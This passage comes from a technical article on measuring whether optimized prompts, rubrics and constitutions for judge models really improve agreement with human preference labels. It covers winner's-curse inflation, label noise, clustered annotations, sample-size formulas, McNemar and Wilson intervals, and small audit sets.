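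A single run can overstate the gain by more than these averages suggest. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA alongside SkillOpt, an optimizer that edits a document of advice and keeps an edit only if it raises the selection score. On questions that require facts from several paragraphs, SkillOpt raised Qwen3.8-27B's selection score from 62.0 to 77.6, but the model's score on 500 held-out questions fell by 3.2 points.

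They also estimated how large a gain luck alone would produce. For a SkillOpt run on mathematics problems with another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, they took the difference between the final and starting versions' scores on each of 50 selection problems and shifted these differences to average zero. They then resampled them with random signs to imitate 20 useless candidates, and kept the best. Half the time, the best useless candidate appeared to gain at least 6.2 points. SkillOpt's actual selection gain was 6.0 points, and its held-out gain was 0.4. GEPA also had a selection gain of 6.0 points on the same task, but it tested only three candidates, on 100 problems. Luck alone would produce a gain above 4.9 points in only one such search out of 20, and GEPA's held-out gain was 4.4 points.

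*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) found a much smaller average overstatement. It used GPT-5 to rewrite prompts for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini on five benchmarks covering law, general knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and privacy. Across the 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 points on held-out tests, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over. The validation sets had only 14 to 32 examples, but each run tried at most three rewrites, which made it less likely to select a prompt that scored well by luck.

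Selection may not be the main cause of the gap in this study, because eight of the 17 runs returned the last rewrite, whatever its score. In the per-run results, those eight gained 7.8 points on validation and 3.4 on the test, while the nine that returned the rewrite with the best validation score gained 8.0 and 6.7. Another possible cause is that, after each round, GPT-5 saw the validation examples whose outcome had changed. But the gap varies widely between runs. Its average of 2.7 points has a standard error of about 2 points, and in six runs the test gain was larger than the validation gain.

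Mitra and Mahmud tracked individual examples, which helps explain this variation. On a test of whether courtroom statements count as hearsay, GPT-4o-mini's new prompt corrected 8 of 49 answers and made 9 others wrong. Accuracy fell by one answer, or 2 points, although 35% of the outcomes had changed. On the 25 validation examples, the same prompt had gained 12 points. If 35% of the outcomes changed there too, the standard error of that gain was about √(0.35/25), or 12 points, so the gain was no larger than an ordinary chance fluctuation.

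In a separate run on the hearsay task, the researchers deliberately let the optimizer read the 64 test examples. Accuracy rose from 69% to 95%, compared with 73% when the optimizer didn't see them. Reading the examples can evidently distort a score far more than choosing among a few candidates does.

A selection score can also be a weak guide to which prompt is best. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) compares selection and test scores for up to about a dozen prompts from each search. Across 34 combinations of model and benchmark, the median correlation was only 0.20. The true correlation is probably higher, because noise in either score lowers it and there were only 80 test examples. The chosen prompts still beat the starting prompts by 3.9 points on average. In *MAGE* (2026), by contrast, prompts that GEPA produced from 30 training examples scored 34.0% on a test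 where the unoptimized prompt scored 62.4%. That test had only 50 questions, but a 28-point drop is too large to attribute to chance.

### Overtuning in hyperparameter search

Machine learning developers have long run a similar search over hyperparameters, the settings they choose before training a model, such as the number of layers in a neural network. They usually try many combinations and keep the one with the lowest error on validation data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalyzed the records of such searches from seven earlier projects.

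They distinguish *meta-overfitting* from *overtuning*. Meta-overfitting is the difference between the chosen setting's validation error and its true error, which corresponds to inflation. Overtuning means that the search had already found a better setting but replaced it with one that only looked better. Suppose a specification starts at 60% held-out agreement, an intermediate version reaches 70%, and the final version, which has the highest selection score, reaches 66%. The overtuning is 4 points. The *relative overtuning* is 0.4, because the search lost 4 of the 10 points it had gained. A value of 1 or more means that it lost the entire gain.

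About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning, and 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1. In about 10%, it was above 1, meaning the final setting was worse than the starting one. The rates varied between projects, from almost none to more than half of all searches. These percentages exclude the 38.5% of searches in which no chosen setting improved the test score by more than 0.001, because dividing by a tiny improvement makes the relative measure meaningless. The excluded group includes searches whose starting setting was the best, so 10% may understate how often a search does harm.

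In 14,400 of the searches, each of which tried 500 settings at random, the odds of overtuning were roughly half as high with 5,000 observations as with 500. Repeated cross-validation, which averages the error over many different splits of the data, lowered the odds by almost 40% compared with a single split. The odds rose as a search tried more settings, but leveled off before the search ended.

Schneider and colleagues studied models trained on numbers in tables and similar data, so their rates may not transfer to prompts. But their sample sizes are similar: a single split of 500 observations left 100 for validation, about as many as someone carefully optimizing a prompt might use. Their results suggest that selecting by the best validation score in a search of that size usually loses little, but occasionally loses all of the search's gains.

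### Evidence from human judgments

Nearly all the prompt experiments above used tasks with right answers, and most used small models. The largest model in Hu and Tang's experiments has 27 billion parameters. The research agent is an exception on both counts, but language models rather than people judged its output. One of its developers checked 45 of these judgments by hand and agreed with the judge 80% of the time on whether a source supported a claim.

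Few studies have measured overstatement with human preference labels. Findeis et al. and Clifford et al. tested constitutions on held-out preference pairs, but measuring the overstatement also requires the same constitution's gain on the pairs used to select it. Granqvist et al. used 20 of their 30 rated answers to optimize the judge, and the remaining 10 were too few to detect an overstatement of several points. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) describes a design that could supply the missing comparison. It used GEPA to match a judge model's scores to physicians' scores, with up to 15 candidate prompts per run and a separate validation subset for choosing among them.

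Until someone makes that comparison, the runs that started from a competent instruction are probably the best guide. A capable judge model already matches many human preferences without a written specification, as GPT-4o did with the AlpacaEval annotators, so it has little room to improve. In the runs that started from a good instruction, 16 examples were enough to produce an apparent improvement of 12 to 15 points when there was no real improvement.

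## What is different about preference labels?

Two careful people might choose different responses, so a preference label that someone disagrees with may not be a mistake. By contrast, if an answer key says that a question asks for a person when it plainly asks for a date, the key is wrong and can be corrected. Preference labels also tend to come in batches from the same few people, and the score depends on a judge model that has its own biases.

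### How label noise hides a difference

Suppose that for each pair, most comparable people would choose the same response, the majority choice. A recorded label differs from the majority choice with probability e, the *label noise*. (This e is unrelated to the individual error in Hu and Tang's model.) Suppose also that e is the same for every pair and doesn't depend on which response the judge model picks.

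Take a specification under which the judge model makes the majority choice on a share a of the pairs. The judge model can match the recorded label in two ways. Either both are the majority choice, which has probability a(1 − e), or both depart from it, which has probability (1 − a)e. So

measured agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

For two specifications with shares a₁ and a₂, the e at the front cancels:

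measured difference = (1 − 2e)(a₁ − a₂)

With 10% noise, a true difference of 5 points looks like 4. With 25% noise it looks like 2.5, and with 50% noise it disappears because the labels are random.

Researchers who train models directly on preference pairs make the same assumption. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) models labels as flipped at a known rate. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) derives the same limit for a trained model, whose expected error is one half when the flip rate is one half. Above that rate, the labels lead to the opposite preference, as they did when Findeis and colleagues reversed all of them.

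Label noise shrinks the measured difference between two specifications but leaves the random error about the same size, so the difference is harder to detect. The error depends almost entirely on the number of pairs and on the *disagreement rate*, the share of pairs on which the judge model chooses differently under the two specifications. Label noise changes neither. The error falls with the square root of the number of pairs, so making up for the noise takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs.

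*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou et al., 2026) reports figures we can use to estimate e. Sixteen experts, all with at least a master's degree, compared 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Three experts judged each pair independently, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Two labels agree if both are the majority choice or neither is, so (1 − e)² + e² = 0.714, which gives e ≈ 17%. The factor 1 − 2e is then 0.65, so a true difference of 10 points looks like 6.5, and detecting it takes 2.3 times as many pairs as with noiseless labels.

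The multiplier is quicker to calculate from Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level of chance and 1 when everyone agrees. If annotators choose the first and second response about equally often, kappa equals (1 − 2e)², so the multiplier is 1 divided by kappa. Lv and colleagues report an overall kappa of 0.428, which again gives 2.3. Kappa was 0.503 for reports on law and regulation, which means twice the data, and 0.348 for reports on the arts, which means almost three times as much.

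Collecting several labels per pair reduces the noise. A majority vote of three such experts would be wrong about 8% of the time, and the multiplier would fall from 2.3 to 1.4. But each pair then uses three labels, so the total number of labels needed rises from 2.3 to 4.2 times what noiseless labelling would take. If paying annotators is the main cost, a team usually does better to label more pairs once each.

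Label noise also makes the winner's curse worse. In the earlier example of four rewrites, the best-looking one led the average by 5.2 points, of which 3.3 were real. If the true gains are gains in agreement with the majority choice, 17% label noise shrinks their standard deviation from 4 points to 2.6, while the standard deviation of the errors stays at 3. The best-looking rewrite then leads by 4.1 points, of which 1.8 are real, so luck accounts for more than half of the lead, up from a little over a third.

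These figures could be too optimistic, because label noise is surely uneven across pairs. Rewording a specification probably changes a judge model's choice most often when the two responses are close in quality, and people also disagree most about those pairs. The pairs that separate two similar specifications would then have the noisiest labels, and the measured difference would shrink more than it would if the noise were even.

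Collecting more labels from the same annotators does not correct errors that favour one specification. If tired annotators tend to pick the longer response, their labels will favour any specification that encourages length, however many pairs they label.

### Does human agreement set a ceiling?

Lv and colleagues call the 71.4% agreement among their experts "a practical upper bound" for any model trained on the labels. Their system, which writes a separate rubric for each request, chose the preferred report in 65.7% of held-out pairs. They conclude that it has closed most of the gap to that bound, and that the remaining error comes largely from ambiguous pairs.

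Human agreement isn't an upper bound, though. Take one pair, and let m be the share of people who would make the majority choice, so that m is at least one half. Two people drawn at random agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². A model that always makes the majority choice agrees with a random person with probability m. The model's advantage is

m − [m² + (1 − m)²] = (1 − m)(2m − 1)

which is never negative. If 80% of people prefer the first response, a model that picks it will agree with a new annotator 80% of the time, while two annotators will agree with each other only 68% of the time. Each annotator is sometimes in the minority, and the model never is.

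The best possible agreement with a new annotator is therefore at least the human-human rate. If all of Lv and colleagues' pairs were equally noisy, this maximum would be 1 − e, or about 83%. It would be lower if the disagreement were concentrated in some of the pairs. In the extreme case, experts would all agree on 43% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 57%. They would then agree with each other 71.4% of the time, and no model could agree with a new annotator more often than that.

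The true ceiling is between 71% and 83%, and three labels per pair aren't enough to narrow that range. With three labels, the share of unanimous pairs can be calculated from the pairwise agreement rate, so it adds no information about how disagreement is spread across pairs. A team that wants to know its ceiling needs at least four labels on some pairs.

Lv and colleagues tested their system against majority votes of three experts, which are less noisy than one expert's label. The ceiling against those votes could be as high as 92%. Their system may have between 6 and 26 points left to gain, so ambiguity may not explain most of its errors. The pairs were also unusually hard to judge, because the researchers discarded weak reports and kept only the two best for each request. Experts would probably agree more often on ordinary pairs.

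Human agreement is still a useful reference point. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge model agreed with each of five experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, with kappas between 0.66 and 0.88. Such a judge represents the group roughly as well as one more expert would, though it may still have room to improve.

### Pairs that share a person, a request or a response

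The standard error given earlier, √(p(1 − p)/n), assumes that the pairs are independent. In practice, one person often labels dozens of pairs, and several pairs often come from the same request. If an annotator dislikes bullet points, a specification that encourages them will lose on many of that person's pairs.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (c − 1)ρ

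Here c is the average number of pairs in a cluster, such as all the pairs from one annotator, and ρ is the correlation between scores within a cluster. The effective sample size is the number of pairs divided by the design effect. Even a weak correlation matters when clusters are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with 25 items per cluster and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is only 29% of the nominal size.

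Suppose five people label 20 pairs each, with the same correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 2.9, so the 100 pairs are worth about 34 independent ones. For a specification with 65% agreement, the standard error rises from 4.8 percentage points to 8.1.

We can estimate the correlation's effect from the scores without knowing the correlation beforehand. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) multiplies the deviations from the overall average for every pair of items in the same cluster, then adds these products to the ordinary variance. The products sum to roughly zero if scores within clusters are unrelated, which leaves the usual standard error, while each cluster counts as a single observation if its scores are perfectly correlated.

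The correction needs many clusters, which small preference datasets rarely have. *GYROval* (2026) cites a customary minimum of about 50, below which the corrected standard error tends to be too small. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test designed to give 5% false positives gives 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several kinds of interval on simulated small, clustered test sets. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model that accounted for the clusters covered the true value as often as they should at every sample size. For a dataset with five annotators, recruiting more people will usually help more than asking the same five for more labels.

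Labels can also depend on each other when pairs share a response. Four responses to one request make six pairs, but these provide less evidence than six independent pairs would. If an annotator ranks the responses consistently, only 24 of the 64 possible patterns of labels can occur, so some labels are predictable from the others. And if the judge model overrates one of the responses, it may get all three pairs containing that response wrong.

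Dependence affects how a team should set aside held-out data. If it splits pairs at random, the same request can end up in both the selection set and the held-out set, and a specification fitted to that request will look better than it is. Lv and colleagues avoided this by splitting their data by request. Annotators can cause the same problem. If the person who dislikes bullet points labelled pairs in both sets, a specification that caters to that dislike will score well on both.

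### What a score under a constitution measures

Clifford and colleagues divide constitutional methods into three roles to separate what the principles contribute to a score from what the judge model adds. The *discoverer* is a model that reads labelled pairs and proposes principles. The *annotator*, also a model here, applies each principle to each pair and votes for one response or for "not applicable". The *executor* makes the final choice from the principles or the annotator's votes. It can be a judge model that reads the whole list of principles, or a simple rule such as a majority vote.

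They tested 18 combinations of three preference datasets and six models, with 520 to 800 training pairs and 128 to 400 test pairs. To build each constitution, they started with an empty list and repeatedly added the principle that most improved the majority vote on the training pairs, until they had 30. They then gave the same 30 principles to different executors. They also tried ICAI+, a refined discovery method. It checks candidate principles on up to 100 training pairs, drops those that rarely apply or are often wrong, and has a model rewrite the mediocre ones using examples of where they succeeded and failed.

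The table shows average agreement with the human labels, in percent. "Priority vote" means following the most accurate principle that applies.

| Executor | Original, training | Original, test | ICAI+, training | ICAI+, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model with the whole list | 66.4 | 64.5 | 67.2 | 65.5 |
| Majority vote | 69.5 | 60.7 | 70.2 | 64.6 |
| Priority vote | 65.2 | 60.1 | 67.6 | 62.5 |

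These are among the few figures that show inflation with preference labels, but they can't show how much a gain was overstated because there is no starting specification to measure it from. With the original principles, the majority vote scored 8.8 points lower on test pairs than on training pairs, and the judge model scored 1.9 points lower. One reason for the difference is that the search maximized the majority vote's score and affected the judge model's only indirectly. Another is that a judge model can rely on its own sense of a good response, which doesn't come from the training pairs.

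The principles could be badly overfitted. In one run on AlpacaEval, the typical selected principle applied to 0.4% of the training pairs, or about two, and was right on all of them. On the test pairs, the selected principles averaged 59% accuracy when they applied. The judge model still reached 68% with this constitution, so much of its success must have come from something other than the principles.

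Clifford and colleagues also compared their step-by-step selection with the simpler ranking that Inverse Constitutional AI uses. The step-by-step method scored 3.7 points higher on the training pairs under a majority vote, but 1.2 points lower on the test pairs. They suggest that the step-by-step method slightly overfitted the training votes.

With ICAI+'s refined principles, the judge model and the majority vote made the same choice on 78% of test pairs, up from 73%. The majority vote's test score rose by almost 4 points, but the judge model's rose by only one. Each of these averages has a margin of error of about 2 points and comes from 18 combinations that share just three datasets, so the one-point gain could easily be chance. The refined principles seem mainly to make explicit what the judge model was already supplying.

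Part of the remaining noise comes from the models that apply the principles. Different models often vote differently on the same principle and pair. Even a single model gave the same vote on repeated runs only about 80% of the time when it rated the principle applicable.

### Consensus among judge models

Because human labels are scarce and judge models are cheap, a team might try to improve a specification by removing whatever makes them disagree. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five judge models from three companies on three datasets with existing human ratings, which cover news summaries (SummEval), medical conversations (HealthBench) and everyday dialogue (USR).

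Han and Kim split each rubric into clauses and found those on which the judge models disagreed most. An editor model then rewrote up to half of the clauses, but no more than five per rubric, after seeing the disputed examples and the judges' reasons but not the human ratings. As a control, it edited the same number of other clauses, which they picked at random.

On the news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised the judges' agreement with each other by 0.069, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Editing the random clauses barely changed it. So the judges' disagreements pointed to ambiguous wording. But the correlation between the judges' rankings and the experts' changed by −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021. The test summaries came from only 20 articles, so that interval may be too narrow, and a small change in either direction remains possible.

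On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. The HealthBench edits changed criteria that applied to only 15% of the test items, which would have diluted any effect. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after editing the disputed clauses than after editing random ones, though each difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Han and Kim explain that an ambiguous clause has several possible readings, and an editor without human labels can't determine which one the annotators intended. If the editor picks a different reading, the judges become consistently wrong. Han and Kim recommend using the judges' disagreements to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the annotators' original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. Adding more judge models to a panel can't replace those labels.

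### Can 70 pairs teach a general rubric?

*Auto-Rubric* (2025) reports that 70 preference pairs are enough to learn a rubric that improves judge models across many kinds of request, even though noise, dependence and the judge model's biases suggest that small preference datasets contain little information. The pairs make up 1.5% of the part of HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, from which they were drawn.

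For each pair, a model proposes criteria that would explain the label and applies them to the pair. If they lead to the wrong choice, the model revises them, up to ten times. The method then pools the criteria from all the pairs and keeps a subset whose meanings differ as much as possible, adding ten pairs at a time until new ones add little variety. Finally, a model organizes the subset into five themes, including clarity and factual accuracy, with practical tips.

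The rule that stopped the process at 70 pairs measures how varied the criteria are, not how well they predict preferences. The step that chooses among criteria doesn't use the labels, so it has little opportunity to overfit them. The revision step can overfit them. After revision, the criteria for individual pairs reproduced 95.8% of the human labels. If HelpSteer3 is as noisy as Lv and colleagues' data, about one label in six departs from the majority choice, so the model must have written criteria that justify many of those labels too.

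The researchers tested the rubric on four public benchmarks for judge models. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, average accuracy rose from 82.5% to 86.3%, and accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 rose from 75.6% to 82.3%. They also repeated the whole procedure five times with different samples of pairs. The scores on RewardBench 2 had a standard deviation of only 0.35 points, so the improvement doesn't depend on a lucky set of 70. (They did use RewardBench 2 and another of the four benchmarks to decide which of three models should write the rubrics, so those two weren't strictly held out. A choice among three is unlikely to account for a gain of almost 7 points.)

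The gain is real, but it's less clear how much of it came from the preference pairs. The researchers also tried a general judging prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark that uses none of the 70 pairs. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3-32B scored 83.2% with that prompt, slightly more than with the learned rubric. Averaged over all four benchmarks, the learned rubric was ahead by 0.8 to 3.3 points for each of six judge models. Principles from Inverse Constitutional AI came within about a point of the learned rubric for four of the six.

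The source of the labels made little difference either. The researchers built a second rubric from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4, rather than people, scored the responses. For every judge model, this rubric's average was within 1.5 points of the average for the rubric learned from human labels. They take this as evidence that the method captures fundamental patterns of preference. The result could equally mean that the benchmarks don't test anything specific to human judgment. Large parts of them cover mathematics, code, factual accuracy and safety, where the better response is often the correct one.

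The evidence on human preferences is more modest. When the researchers applied the five themes one at a time, each theme favoured the human-preferred response in 59% to 68% of the cases where it favoured either response. These results are close to those of Clifford and colleagues' constitutions. Seventy pairs may be enough to recover broad criteria such as clarity, accuracy and completeness, which a capable model could nearly have written unaided.

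Broad criteria are much less useful when both responses are already good. On Lv and colleagues' pairs of strong reports, judgments based on a general rubric written by people matched the experts' 48.8% of the time, no better than guessing. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark of difficult pairs on which surface features often mislead judges. A judge model scored 59.0% with rubrics it wrote itself and 83.1% with rubrics people wrote for each request. The paper's method scored 82.8% by learning a large bank of specific criteria and selecting a few for each request. It learned them from 36,591 HelpSteer3 pairs, more than 500 times as many as *Auto-Rubric* used.

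## How many held-out comparisons does a claim of improvement need?

A held-out set removes the bias of the selection score but leaves random error, so the number of pairs a team needs depends on its claim. About 350 pairs are enough to say that a specification agrees with people roughly 65% of the time, but showing that it beats the old specification by 2 points can take several thousand. Both figures apply only if the team scores the held-out set once, after the search ends, because revising the specification based on that score would bring back the winner's curse.

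### Measuring one agreement rate

Suppose a team wants to state the agreement of a finished specification to within 5 points, with 95% confidence. In a bell curve, 95% of draws fall within 1.96 standard errors of the mean, so 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) has to equal 0.05. With p = 0.65, this gives

n = 1.96² × 0.65 × 0.35 / 0.05² ≈ 350

The calculation assumes the measured rate follows a bell curve, which is only approximately true. *Hoeffding's inequality* doesn't need that approximation. It guarantees that the chance of the measured rate missing the true rate by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²), for any number n of independent pairs and any true rate. Setting this bound to 5% and t to 0.05 gives n = ln 40 / (2 × 0.05²), or about 740 pairs, which is about twice as many as the bell-curve calculation requires.

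A team might also use the held-out set to choose the best of ten finalists. To keep all ten measured rates within 5 points of the truth, it can allow each a 0.5% chance of missing, so that the chances add up to at most 5%. Hoeffding's inequality then gives n = ln 400 / (2 × 0.05²), or about 1,200 pairs, while the normal approximation gives about 720. With at least 95% probability, the winner's score will be within 5 points of its true agreement. A hundred finalists would take only about 1,660 pairs by Hoeffding's inequality, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of their number. The team has to fix the list of finalists before it scores any of them.

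### Comparing two specifications on the same pairs

Most teams already have a specification and want to know whether a new one is better. They should score both on the same pairs, because many pairs are easy or hard for both, and subtracting one score from the other removes this shared variation.

For each pair, let d be +1 if only the new specification matches the label, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if both match or both miss. The average of d is the gain in agreement, Δ. With two responses to choose from, the judge model's choices differ under the two specifications exactly when one of them matches the label and the other misses. So d² is 1 on every disagreement and 0 elsewhere, and its average is the disagreement rate, q. The variance of d is the average of d² minus the square of the average of d, which gives

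standard error of the gain = √((q − Δ²)/n)

Hu and Tang use the same variance for their measured gains. This variance explains why similar specifications are easier to compare than unrelated ones. If two specifications rarely lead to different choices, the measured difference between them has little noise.

A sample size also depends on how often the team is willing to be wrong. A two-sided 5% test reports a difference when the measured gain is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time if there is no real difference. The test's *power* is the chance that it detects a real gain of a given size. For 80% power, the true gain has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the 1.96 threshold, since 80% of draws from a bell curve fall above a point 0.84 standard errors below its mean. The true gain must therefore be 2.8 standard errors in total. Solving for n gives

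n = 2.8² × (q − Δ²)/Δ²

This is the formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, written for forced choices. With a disagreement rate of 20%, the team needs about 150 pairs to detect a gain of 10 points, 620 for 5 points and 3,900 for 2 points. If it instead tested the two specifications on separate samples, and the old one scored 65% and the new one 75%, it would need about 330 pairs for each.

The table gives the number of pairs for other disagreement rates. The number in brackets is how many of those pairs should be disagreements.

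| Disagreement rate | Gain of 10 points | Gain of 5 points | Gain of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 (7) | 310 (31) | 1,950 (195) |
| 20% | 150 (30) | 620 (124) | 3,900 (780) |
| 30% | 230 (68) | 930 (280) | 5,900 (1,760) |

The entry of 70 pairs is rough, because a normal approximation is unreliable with about seven disagreements.

Small gains take many comparisons to confirm, and the gains from optimization are often small once a team has a competent specification. GEPA's real gains, for example, were 1.6 and 4.1 points when it started from its own best program. Confirming a gain of 4 points at a 20% disagreement rate takes almost 1,000 pairs. Similarly, the worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* needs 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points, and the paper suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions.

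*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) warns that small test sets can reliably detect only large improvements. Suppose the team with the tablecloth question checks its winner on 100 fresh pairs, the true gain is 5 points, and the disagreement rate is 20%. The test will detect the gain only about one time in five. A nonsignificant result therefore shows very little about whether the specification improved.

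All these figures are for agreement with the recorded labels. If the team instead wants to detect a 10-point gain in agreement with the majority choice, and its labels are as noisy as those of Lv and colleagues' experts, it needs about 350 pairs rather than 150.

### Labelling only the disagreements

A team can measure the disagreement rate without labels by running the judge model under both specifications on new pairs and counting how often its choices differ. This is worth doing before hiring annotators, because the disagreement rate is the largest possible gain. If the two specifications lead to different choices on 4% of pairs, the new one can't be more than 4 percentage points better, even if annotators prefer its choice on all of those pairs.

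To compare two specifications, a team only needs to label the pairs on which the judge model's choices differ. When the choices are the same, either both match the label or both miss it. To detect a gain of 10 points at a 20% disagreement rate, the team can run the judge model on 150 pairs and label only about 30. With exactly 30 disagreements, the new specification has to match the label on at least 21 for its advantage to be significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level. If its true gain is 10 points, it matches the label on three quarters of the disagreements on average, and it will reach 21 about 80% of the time.

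The saving depends on having only two choices. In a task with 50 categories, two instructions can produce different answers that are both wrong, so the team can't use some of the labelled disagreements to judge which instruction is better.

This method measures the difference between the two specifications' agreement rates, but not either rate itself. To claim that the new specification agrees with people 70% of the time, the team needs labels on a random sample of all pairs. The unlabelled pairs should resemble the requests the specification will be used on, and annotators shouldn't know which specification chose which response. Labels on disagreements may be noisier than labels on ordinary pairs.

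Some disagreements come from the judge model's own randomness. Hu and Tang set the models doing the tasks to always pick the most likely next word, which should make their answers repeatable. But when they scored the same starting instruction in different runs, up to 1.5% of the results changed on the classification tasks and up to 9.8% on the mathematics problems. Running one specification twice on the same pairs shows how many disagreements to expect from randomness alone.

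Repeated runs can also reduce the noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives an example with 198 questions and quite random answers, where averaging ten answers per question instead of using one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. If the judge model replies with a single letter and no reasoning, a team can remove this source of noise without repeated runs by using the probability the model assigns to each letter. The paper advises against reducing noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, because that changes the behaviour being measured.

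### Intervals for small samples

The usual 95% interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on a bell-curve approximation justified by the central limit theorem (CLT). In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how often such intervals contain the true value. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they simulated 200 test sets at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and smaller test sets did worse. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed data, also contained the true accuracy less than 95% of the time.

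The approximation fails worst near 0% and 100%, because the standard error is calculated from the measured rate and shrinks to zero at both ends. If a specification matches all 20 held-out pairs, the usual interval runs from 100% to 100%, as though there were no uncertainty. If it matches 18 of 20, the interval runs from 77% to 103%.

The *Wilson interval* avoids both problems. It includes every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, using the standard error that the possible true rate would produce. For 18 matches out of 20, it runs from 70% to 97%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. After S matches in n pairs, the Bayesian interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting Beta distribution, which has parameters 1 + S and 1 + n − S. They advise against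 the Clopper-Pearson interval, which guarantees at least the stated coverage but is wider than necessary.

The choice of interval matters much less for a single agreement rate near 65% than their simulation suggests, because many of their simulated accuracies were close to 0 or 1, where the usual interval performs worst. With a true rate of 65% and 100 pairs, the usual interval contains that rate about 94% of the time.

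The danger is greater in comparisons, because only the pairs on which two specifications disagree help show which is better. Suppose they choose differently on 4 of 40 held-out pairs, and the new one is right on all four. The measured gain is 10 points, and the usual interval runs from about 1 to 19 points, so the improvement looks statistically significant. But if the specifications were equally good, the four disagreements would be like fair coin tosses, which all land the same way 12.5% of the time, so the evidence is much weaker than the interval implies.

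McNemar's test, the standard test for two classifiers scored on the same examples, uses only the disagreements. Its exact version is the coin-toss calculation above, and its large-sample version uses a normal approximation. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the versions on small and moderate samples. They describe the exact test as too cautious, while large-sample tests often give more false positives than they should. They favour a compromise called the *mid-p* test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Five wins out of five have a p-value of 6.25% in the exact test and 3.1% in the mid-p test. Four wins out of four are not significant in either. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* applies the mid-p test whenever two classifiers differ on fewer than 20 examples, which is a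 sensible rule for specifications too.

A significance test does not measure the size of the gain. Suppose the new specification wins 22 of 30 disagreements among 150 pairs, a measured gain of 9.3 points. The Wilson interval for its share of wins runs from 56% to 86%. The gain equals the disagreement rate multiplied by the difference between its shares of wins and losses. If the disagreement rate is held at 20%, the interval for the gain runs from about 2 to 14 points. The new specification is probably better, but the improvement could be trivial. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model of both specifications' scores on the same examples, which takes more work but also gives the probability that the new one is better.

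### When the pairs come from few sources

These calculations treat the pairs as independent. If the pairs come in clusters, such as many from one annotator, the team has to multiply the required number of pairs by the design effect, which grows with cluster size and the correlation within clusters.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much scores vary when test problems share a source. The problems came from GSM-Symbolic, a collection of mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The usual 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

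Clustering reduced the effective sample size much less on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Repositories accounted for only about 3% of the variation in results, compared with about three quarters for templates on GSM-Symbolic. A set of 40 tasks from two repositories still gave as much information as about 26 tasks drawn at random.

A team can't estimate the correlation from a held-out set with only a few sources, but it can use earlier data. Qiu estimated it from a separate pilot and widened the usual intervals by the square root of the design effect. On the concentrated sets, the widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. Intervals from resampling whole templates in the test set contained it only 85% of the time with ten templates. For preference data, the selection set could serve as the pilot if it records who labelled each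 pair.

For a comparison, the design effect depends on the correlation between values of d from the same annotator. An annotator with unusual taste may lower the scores of both specifications equally, which cancels in the difference. But if the new specification encourages brevity and the annotator dislikes short answers, the new specification will lose most of that annotator's disagreements. With 20 pairs per annotator and a correlation of 0.1 between these differences, the design effect is again 2.9, so detecting a gain of 5 points takes about 1,800 pairs instead of 620.

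### What a 64-example audit can do

Hu and Tang tested how well a small held-out set, the audit set, corrects the gain an optimizer reports. After 19 rounds, they scored the starting and current instructions on the audit set, which the optimizer had never used for selection. They compared the gain on this set with the gain on 300 other held-out examples. The table gives the results in percentage points for 151 runs with 16 selection examples. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which includes both bias and random variation.

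| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-set score | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Audit with 16 examples | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 32 examples | 64 | −0.1 | 7.7 |
| Audit with 64 examples | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit with 128 examples | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

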